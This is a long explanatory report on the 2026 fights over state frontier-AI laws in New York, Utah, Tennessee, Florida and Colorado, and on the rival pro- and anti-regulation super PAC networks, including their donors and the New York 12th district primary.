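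New York is hiring staff to enforce its law. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to police the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul has also said the state could require an AI "kill switch", Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office can enforce the existing law and ask companies for more information, but requiring a shutdown mechanism would probably take a new law.

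## Bills blocked or cut back in Utah, Florida and Colorado

In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286 in Utah, a conservative state. The bill kept the main duties, revenue threshold and reporting deadline of California's frontier AI law. Its main addition would have required a child-protection plan from large developers with a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

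### How the Utah bill died

A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27. On February 5, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means setting a bill aside on the floor without a vote. The House did not take it up again before the session ended on March 6.

On February 12, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, begins "We are categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It contained no legal argument or request for amendments.

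The dated record of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that Snider shelved the bill a week before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused the shelving. It also shows that the bill never left the House. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead puts the memo a few days before Snider's motion, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate.

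Private pressure from the White House might have prompted Snider's motion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had held several conversations with Fiefia over the previous two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. The first of these took place around the time of the motion. A source told Axios that one official had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. The memo then made it much harder to revive the bill. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

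Utah's Republican leaders also said they had doubts of their own. They opposed laws on how companies develop AI, which they feared would push developers to countries with laxer rules. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned White House concerns about national security but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

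The strongest version of this argument is probably that a small state office should not collect reports about models that could help someone build a weapon. That would justify changing who receives the reports, which the White House did not request. The bill also imposed requirements on companies, not the federal government. Schultz may have been repeating a concern he had just heard from Washington, so his doubts are hard to treat as independent of the pressure.

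The obstacle was not Governor Spencer Cox, who said a week after the memo that regulation "should be left to the states" and that he would get involved when companies sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah.

The White House's usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies poorly to this bill. The newsletter modelrepublic pointed out in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* that Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had praised New York's governor for moving the RAISE Act closer to California's text. Fiefia had started from that text, and his bill included a way to fit its incident reports to a future federal rule. A company that already complied with California's law would have had little more to do in Utah beyond the child-protection plan. But a Republican state adopting California's rules would have made them look like a national consensus while the administration was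 preparing to ask Congress to override them.

### Whose money was in Utah

The campaign money that reporters traced to the bill came from its supporters. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, days before he introduced the bill, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s "Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy". Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored California's law, then commissioned a poll in which 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported the bill. Encode paid for a mass-texting campaign based on the results. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist.

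A poll commissioned by a bill's supporters probably overstates how much voters care about it. Still, the advocates could not get a floor vote even with money, a Republican sponsor, unanimous committee support and a sympathetic governor.

The industry's super PACs do not seem to have played a part in Utah. The AI election money that Deseret News (2026) found there arrived in June, three months after the session, and went to congressional primaries. About $880,000 of it came from a committee that favors regulation and $450,000 from Leading the Future's Democratic arm. Technology companies may have lobbied legislators quietly, and they had an ally in Sacks, a technology investor. But the people who visibly pressed Utah to drop the bill worked for the president.

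Fiefia also lost a narrower bill on companion chatbots, which are built to imitate friendship or romance. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human, and would have banned sexual and self-harm content for them. Schultz had promised that the House would pass the bill, and it did, 68–1. The bill then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Its defeat is harder to blame on the White House, because the White House memo did not mention it and Sacks had said he was not pushing back on child safety.

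The evidence of presidential pressure is stronger in Tennessee. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, sponsored a bill that at first resembled the California and New York laws. On April 7 he told a committee that it "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The amended bill covered only chatbots, and Yager assured his colleagues that it did not regulate a company just for being a frontier developer. White House officials also spoke to lawmakers in Nebraska, where a Republican's bill on AI risk management was similarly narrowed to chatbots.

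In March, 50 Republican legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills. But they were relying on the leader of their own party to restrain his staff. The calls to Tennessee and Nebraska became public a month later.

### Fiefia's election

Fiefia was meanwhile running for the state Senate against the incumbent, fellow Republican Dan McCay. During the campaign he criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He won the June 23 primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088 (69.5% to 30.5%), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). By late November he was senator-elect, and he has said he will keep working on AI in the Senate.

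Several things besides anger at the White House may explain McCay's loss. He had sponsored a bill providing about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, which is outside his district, and had angered conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. He also blamed gas and grocery prices. Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost his own primary the same night after a fight over a data center. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) describes a general revolt against incumbents who seemed not to listen. Fiefia told the paper that the issues he heard about most were affordability, growth and protecting children online.

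Fiefia's win suggests that a Republican can loudly defy the administration on AI without being punished by Republican primary voters. It was not a win over the super PACs, since none is known to have spent against him. Voters' support would not have saved HB 286 either, because the White House only needed legislative leaders who would rather not quarrel with the president over one bill.

### Florida's governor against his own House

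Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that was mostly about consumers and children, not catastrophic risk. It would have required companion chatbot companies to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account and to let parents see the child's conversations. It would also have restricted state contracts with certain AI companies. The state Senate passed the bill 35–2 on March 4, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026).

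The House speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it up and told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. DeSantis called a special session for late April to redraw the state's congressional districts and added the AI bill to the agenda. The Senate passed it again on April 28. Minutes after opening the House, Perez announced that the chamber would deal only with the maps because nobody had filed House bills on the governor's other topics, according to WLRN (2026). The bill died a second time without a House vote.

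DeSantis wrote that the House had caved to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026). There is some evidence of outside pressure: modelrepublic reported that White House officials had contacted Florida legislators about opposing the bill. But Perez had been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker in 2025. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) describes Perez's House as "staunchly opposed to most DeSantis ideas", and Perez rejected the governor's vaccine proposal in the same announcement as the AI bill. He could therefore have rejected the AI bill without pressure from technology companies.

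The administration's position probably made the refusal easier, because Perez could block a child-safety bill that 35 senators had supported and describe the decision as loyalty to Trump. WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* reports that he also argued AI policy belonged at the federal level. That position is reasonable, but Congress had passed no law on the subject for Florida to defer to.

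The AI industry had a clearer interest in who would be Florida's next governor. The state constitution barred DeSantis from running again in 2026, and his successor could revive his proposals or veto similar ones. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed in February 2025, six months before the network existed. Because Donalds already had the most valuable endorsement in a Republican primary, the race is a poor measure of what AI money can do. Such a donation may earn goodwill with a future governor even if it changes no votes.

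Nor did the House's refusal protect the companies from the state altogether. Florida sued OpenAI in June, only weeks after the special session.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Of the three states, only Colorado had already enacted the law in dispute. Its AI Act of 2024, the discrimination law that Trump's order named, required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful bias and to assess the risk of it in advance. The law did not address frontier models escaping control or helping to make weapons, so its fate mattered more to civil-rights and consumer groups than to AI safety advocates.

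Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 with a letter listing his reservations, and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other employers lobbied for changes. In August 2025, after talks on a rewrite broke down, legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026. By November, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, was criticizing its costs to employers.

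All of this happened before Trump signed his executive order in December 2025. xAI sued the following spring, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. On May 14, about three weeks after the department joined, Polis signed a replacement for the old law, which had never taken effect. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved in a decision about them.

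Colorado might have changed its law in May even without the lawsuit, although the sequence of events looks like a surrender to it. The state's regular legislative session ends in May, and the old law was due to start on June 30, so legislators who wanted to change it before then had to act that month. Polis and Weiser, the officials with the most say over the law's future, had also wanted changes well before the case began.

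The suit may still have affected the terms. Legislators who preferred the old law could no longer assume that blocking the rewrite would preserve it, because a federal court might strike the old law down. That risk strengthens the side asking for concessions, even if the legal argument is weak. Stronger evidence would be a supporter of the old law saying they accepted the notice rule because of the litigation, as Yager cited the phone call in Tennessee.

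Companies paid lobbyists for two years to get the law delayed and softened, and xAI paid lawyers to challenge it. The governor largely agreed with the companies, so it is hard to say how much their spending affected the outcome.

In April 2026 the Justice Department filed a complaint against Colorado's AI law, joining a case brought by xAI. In June the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no sign of having gone to court against a state AI law. That is accurate only in the narrow sense that the administration had not started a case of its own. By then Colorado's law was gone as well, so no federal challenge to a state AI law still in force was visible.

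### What the threats achieved

Congress had refused to stop states from regulating AI, but the administration partly did so on its own. In Utah and Tennessee, the White House relied on calls and a memo from the president's staff to Republicans. The threat of a lawsuit explains little of the administration's success, because nobody can sue over a bill that has not passed, and Trump's order directed officials to look for onerous laws, not proposals.

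The order may have added to the pressure on Utah's legislators. Their session ended five days before the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due, so they had to decide while they still had reason to expect a federal crackdown. Legislators who met later in the year, after the department had missed its deadline, had less reason to expect one.

White House pressure on Republicans kept rules like California's and New York's out of the Republican states where it intervened. It could not suspend those two states' laws, as a moratorium passed by Congress would have, and Illinois enacted its own law in July, after Utah's bill had failed. The resulting pattern makes frontier AI laws look like a Democratic project, which makes it easier to ask Republicans in Congress to override them.

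## Public First and the money behind regulation

Public First, the advocates' largest election network, had one founder from each party, even as frontier AI laws were coming to look like a Democratic project. Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, announced the network in November 2025, three months after Leading the Future launched. Public First's initial goal was $50 million. Stewart said at the time that oversight of powerful AI "isn't a partisan issue" (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

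### How the network fits together

Carson and Stewart began with two super PACs, according to an article carried by the Institute for Family Studies. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, Public First, collects money from named donors and passes most of it on. In the second quarter of 2026 it raised about $3.4 million and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action, the parent organization, is a 501(c)(4) that runs issue ads and gives money to the super PACs.

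Leading the Future has a similar structure, but its money moves in the opposite direction, from a super PAC with named donors to a nonprofit that runs issue ads. This difference greatly affects what voters can find out about where the money comes from.

Supporters thought Public First could compete with much less money than its rival. The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first dollars spent in a primary help a candidate more than later ones because they make the candidate's name known. Polls also show that most voters want more regulation of AI. A politician who can get money from either side therefore has good reason to choose the side that voters prefer.

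### Named and unnamed donors

Carson said in February 2026 that the group had raised nearly $50 million. In June it announced a total of more than $80 million, including $20 million from the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending. These figures all come from the group, which does not say who gave the money.

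One donor, Anthropic, publicly identified itself. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million on July 21. The February gift was a quarter of the total announced in June.

Federal records list the people who gave directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million on May 4. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, five Anthropic employees gave it almost $2.2 million more in June, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment research. Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000. People at Anthropic gave more than 90% of what that committee raised in the quarter.

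A much larger sum reached the super PACs through the nonprofit. As of the first-quarter filings, the nonprofit had sent them at least $5.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. It gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more in the second quarter. These transfers equal about three quarters of the $20 million that CNBC says the network had spent by the end of June. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift for elections, so the money must have come from other donors, whom the public cannot identify.

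Transformer finds it ironic that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. In April, Public First Action was the only AI-related nonprofit of its kind sending money to super PACs. Leading the Future, its main opponent, named all of its super PAC's donors, although the nonprofit it funds probably has other, undisclosed donors.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is legal and common, and some donors may have a good reason to stay unnamed. An OpenAI employee, for example, may not want to be seen opposing the company's president. But voters deciding whether to trust an ad have the same interest in knowing who paid for it, whichever side it supports. The secrecy also makes it hard for Public First Action to accuse its opponents of hiding their aims.

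### Money that may not buy votes

Anthropic (2026) said in announcing its first gift that the money would support public education and AI safeguards. The announcement did not mention any ban on using the money for elections, and journalists assumed there was none. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reflects this misunderstanding.

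Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the record for two months. Anthropic disclosed the condition in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The company was more open about its second gift, writing in July that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

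A gift restricted to education can still let a group spend more on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the tax rules to mean that a 501(c)(4) must keep campaign work below half of its spending. If other donors give the group $20 million, it can spend just under $10 million on elections, with the rest going to work such as polling and issue ads. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education only, the group's total rises to $40 million, and it can spend almost all of the other donors' money on elections, about twice as much as before.

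Public First Action probably didn't need the extra room. By its own figures, it had raised about $60 million from other donors by June. Under the usual reading of the tax rule, it could have spent almost $30 million on elections without any help from Anthropic, and it had sent its super PACs only about half that amount. Transformer cautions that the real limit may be well below half.

The gift probably helped more in other ways, since it could pay for ads that praise politicians without telling anyone how to vote. In one campaign, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, even though it may well help Gottheimer with voters.

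The mistaken reports also helped Public First, because they led politicians and donors to think that a fast-growing AI company was ready to pay for campaigns against Leading the Future. When the error became known, Transformer suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". By the end of June that judgment looked too harsh, because unnamed donors had supplied far more election money than the April filings showed.

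### One AI company against another?

Molly White told NPR that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as Michigan Public reported. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future accused Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" of trying to buy a seat in Congress for Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, according to Fortune (2026).

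Donations from employees of Anthropic's rivals are some of the best evidence against this view. By June, two OpenAI employees had given a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a newer pro-regulation committee, and another had given $200,000 to a group supporting Bores, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Their donations opposed a network that OpenAI's president helps to fund. Anthropic employees who donate may be protecting the value of their shares, but that motive can't explain why people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave to the same side.

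OpenAI's staff influenced the contest beyond their donations. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an internal revolt at OpenAI. The withdrawn gift was many times what OpenAI's employees are known to have given to the pro-regulation side.

Still, Anthropic matters much more to Public First than any other known donor. White's tracker describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. That is accurate for the election money whose donors are named, but too strong for the total, since the source of most of it is not public.

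Citation Needed reports that critics also accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to get the government to write rules that benefit its business. Anthropic answers that good rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also says that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller firms.

This is a good answer for transparency laws, because the three state laws put their main duties only on the largest developers, including Anthropic.

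The charge is stronger against other items on Anthropic's list. In July the company asked for tighter export controls on AI chips and for action against "distillation attacks", which copy a model's abilities. Both policies may be good for national security, as Anthropic argues, but they would also directly protect the company from Chinese competitors. Anthropic also wants independent evaluation of the most capable models and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous ones. Those rules could stop Anthropic's own products, but a company with large revenues could afford to comply more easily than a newcomer could.

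A rule that benefits Anthropic can also be good for the public, but the company's stake in it is a reason for legislators to get advice on the details from people who don't work there.

### What it asks of candidates

The network's priorities fall into four areas, as Anthropic listed them in February:

- transparency about how frontier developers manage risk;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
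- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on the nearest severe dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks made with AI.

None of these would halt AI development. They are closer to the state laws already in force than to the pause that some AI safety advocates want.

That month Public First Action also began sending a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. The questions covered transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The group said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

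The network applied these tests loosely in its early choices. The first ad praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her children's online safety bill and for another bill that would write into law the national framework Trump had called for. Defending Our Values then advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. Neither cause puts a duty on American frontier developers. In Texas the network supported Colin Allred, a Democrat, and Alexandra Mealer, a Republican, both of whom had said little publicly about AI. A representative said they had expressed "strong views" in private, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Voters have no way to check that, and a candidate could easily drop a private view after the election.

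Public First tended to pick closer primaries than Leading the Future, whose early favorites mostly won easily. Spending on close races puts a group's win record at greater risk, but it is more likely to change the result.

In July the group announced a $15 million campaign for about a dozen Republican members of Congress. The first ads cost more than $7 million and featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the group could only have been rewarding his past support or encouraging more of it.

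Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, already had a $5 million pledge from Leading the Future. Public First's ads praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption, the policy Leading the Future most wants. He had also signaled support for Ron DeSantis's failed "AI Bill of Rights".

By October the three super PACs had reported $23.3 million of independent expenditures in 14 races, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Bores alone accounted for $13.2 million of that. In July Carson had told CNBC that he planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. The tracker leaves out issue ads, so the network's reach was wider than these figures show, but its direct election work was much more concentrated than he had planned.

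Two thirds of the Public First network's total spending supported Democrats, but that majority comes from Bores's race. Without it, the network spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans.

### Why the ads talk about something else

In the last week before North Carolina's March primary, Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. According to *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026), the ads presented her as an opponent of Trump and his immigration raids, and none mentioned AI. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, a progressive group that supported Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam. Unlike Foushee, Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centers.

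The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, collected more than 175 ads from both sides and found that most do not discuss AI as an issue, Jenkins reports. One reason is that voters care more about other things. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of over 6,000 people, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). An ad about health care or the cost of living may therefore win a candidate more votes than one about safety frameworks.

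Carson has also defended the approach on the merits. According to Political Bytes (2026), he says voters' worries about the cost of living can't be separated from technology policy, because voters want to know whether the economy works for ordinary people or only for tech billionaires. That may be a fair account of what voters think, but the same reasoning would justify almost any ad.

Public First's message, like Fairshake's ads, is aimed partly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First wants politicians to know they can count on its support if they lead on regulation. In June, Carson promised that no official who backs safeguards "will stand alone".

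This method gives up part of the advantage that was supposed to make Public First effective with less money. Voters can reward a candidate for supporting AI rules only if they know about that support. If both networks advertise about health care, voters learn nothing about AI from either, and the network with more money has the advantage. So Andrabi's complaint is also a practical problem for the advocates.

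### Gifts straight to the campaigns

Individual supporters can also give hard money, meaning donations made directly to campaigns. Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, totaling more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. About 70 people gave, averaging over $12,500 each. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of their largest donors seem to work on safety. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose employees gave to some of the same candidates.

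The two main recipients were Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law and was running for Congress in San Francisco. Mission Local found that by June, 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000.

These sums are tiny next to super PAC budgets, but a campaign can do more with the money than a super PAC could. It can hire staff, hold rallies and choose its own message, while a super PAC can't consult the candidate and may get the message wrong. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates usually want their own campaigns fully funded before they get outside help. Donations from individuals also attract less hostility than ads from an industry committee.

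The legal cap makes the number of donors more important than their wealth. Brockman could put $12.5 million into Leading the Future, but he could give any one House candidate no more than $7,000 across the primary and the general election, the same limit that applied to each Anthropic engineer. Dozens of well-paid supporters who all give the maximum to the same few candidates can therefore give more hard money than a handful of billionaires. Many of these donors belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, which helps explain why their gifts are so concentrated.

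In April, Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary corporate PAC that can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, each giving at most $5,000 a year, and it plans to support both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It had raised only $119,019 by late May. The company also spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

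Leading the Future, a network designed to frighten politicians away from regulation, has helped its opponents raise money to protect those politicians. Several donors say they gave because of the network. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism in New York, told Curi that he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money shaped the positions of most candidates. Cohen gave a similar reason for his $500,000 donation.

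### Other committees, and the risk of taking sides

Advocates and individual donors on the safety side had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to figures given to Curi. Public First was the largest group, but others had joined it:

- Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June, had raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Its supporters include union members, technology workers and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.
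- Dream NYC supported Bores. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave it $790,000.
- You Can Push Back, the super PAC of the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million on the same race.
- Tomorrow Together supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centers, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

Guardrails Alliance is more partisan than Public First. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration are on the wrong side of public opinion on AI, and that Democrats should step "boldly" into the space this leaves. The group also opposes some Democrats, and others in the party have warned that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

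Leading the Future replied that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The group has an interest in discouraging its opponents, but it is right that a law needs votes from both parties, since neither has had 60 senators since early 2010. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican senators will find it harder to vote for such a law.

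Thomas's approach makes more sense as a way to win elections. A party that campaigns on AI rules gives voters a clear choice, and Republicans who lose seats over the issue might change their position. She said this depends on everyone recognizing AI as a central reason for the losses, which is hard to establish when so few of the ads mention it.

Public First's spending on Republicans hedges against this danger but can't remove it. Curi reports that in September, Trump's allies opened a new line of attack on Anthropic and effective altruists. Republicans who accept the network's help now have to consider whether its best-known donor could hurt them with the president's supporters.

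## The 2026 primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought their most expensive contest over a House seat in Manhattan. New York's 12th district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU (2026). Jerry Nadler, first elected to the House in 1992, was retiring, and the district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June 23 primary would almost certainly replace him.

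### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future announced that Alex Bores would be its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" American AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). They meant the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Bores writes in The Nation (*Alex Bores*, 2026) that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him, then raised that to at least $10 million three weeks later.

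Bores thought the industry feared him because he had worked in technology for nearly a decade and had beaten it once in Albany. He was also an easier target than a sitting member of Congress, who would have had an established base of voters and could have retaliated after winning.

But defeating Bores was unlikely to give the industry a friendlier representative. His main rival, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Newsday that such a liberal district was an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nothing to promote anyone else in the race. The campaign seems aimed much more at warning other politicians than at gaining a vote in the House.

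### What the advertisements said

One early ad did make the industry's case about AI, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad in December. In January it spent $326,000 on another, about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir. The ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims false and defamatory, but Think Big did not back down, according to City & State (2026). Bores says he quit Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement.

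The charge was strange coming from this group, since one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. But it suited a Democratic electorate angry about Trump's immigration raids. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the network avoided talking about AI safety because its own position was so unpopular.

By June the theme of the attacks had changed again. During a televised debate, one commercial break contained five ads, three of them about Bores. Think Big's ad claimed he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). By then several committees were spending millions to support him in response to Leading the Future's attacks, and Leading the Future could use that spending as evidence against him.

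Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy and one of Bores's opponents in the primary, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, not two companies. Employees of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had given his campaign about $170,000 by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

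### How Bores used the attacks

Bores treated the attack as an endorsement from the start. Common Dreams reported him saying that if companies feared regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". The Tech Oversight Project (2025) claimed in a press release headline the same day that the attacks would bolster his reputation as an AI safety champion. A week before the vote, Bores called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" in The Nation.

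His allies also attacked the super PAC in their ads. One used a robotic voice that introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". In another, Guardrails Alliance told viewers that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy the seat (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*). Unlike most AI election ads, these told voters about the AI industry while linking it to something Democrats already disliked.

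Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores content, along with evidence linking them to Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, according to The Verge Today. The super PAC declined to comment. If the link is real, voters saw political messages without knowing who was behind them, a practice Bores's side accused the industry of using.

### When help arrived

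For about three months, Leading the Future was the only AI network spending heavily on the race. *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (Bellan, 2026) reports that Public First's network got involved in February. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent $484,000 by March 5. Dream NYC and You Can Push Back also joined before June, and Guardrails Alliance bought its first ads five days before the vote. Larsen said he got involved as a direct result of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

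The table shows running totals for the two main committees. The figures through June 22 come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built on federal filings. The last row comes from two pages of Transformer's tracker, *Think Big* (2026) and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
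| March 27 | $2.4 million | $0.5 million |
| May 4 | $2.6 million | $1.9 million |
| May 22 | $3.7 million | $2.5 million |
| June 5 | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| June 13 | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| June 19 | $8.2 million | $8.3 million |
| June 22 | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |
| December 1 | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

The FEC filing *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) puts Think Big's total at $6.47 million on June 8, which supports the figures in the middle of the table.

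Bores's supporters ultimately spent much more than the industry, but they spent much of it late. Politico later wrote that pro-Bores money "dwarfed" the industry's, which describes the final totals but not most of the campaign. Jobs and Democracy passed Think Big only around June 19, and more than half of its money appeared in filings after June 13. With the other pro-Bores committees included, the gap was smaller, and his side was briefly ahead in early June, before Think Big reported another $2.1 million.

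### Why the totals differ

Reports agree that about $8 million was spent against Bores. In his statement after the defeat, Bores put the figure at "over $10 million", which matches Leading the Future's pledge but not its reported spending.

The other side's spending totals are harder to reconcile. On election night, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and Citation Needed's October count was $13.2 million. Transformer's tracker gives $15 million. All three figures cover the same network, so the difference cannot come from including outside committees. Committees report each large ad purchase within a day or two and again in a regular report, so one tracker may have counted some purchases twice. Another may instead have missed late corrections.

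The $19 million reported by Rogelberg covers every pro-regulation committee in the race. Larsen pledged about $3.5 million, Dream NYC received $790,000 from its main donor, and Guardrails Alliance spent about $250,000, for a total of roughly $4.5 million. Adding that to $13.2 million gives nearly $18 million, and adding it to $15 million gives $19.5 million. The published totals for the whole pro-regulation side fall within or close to that range.

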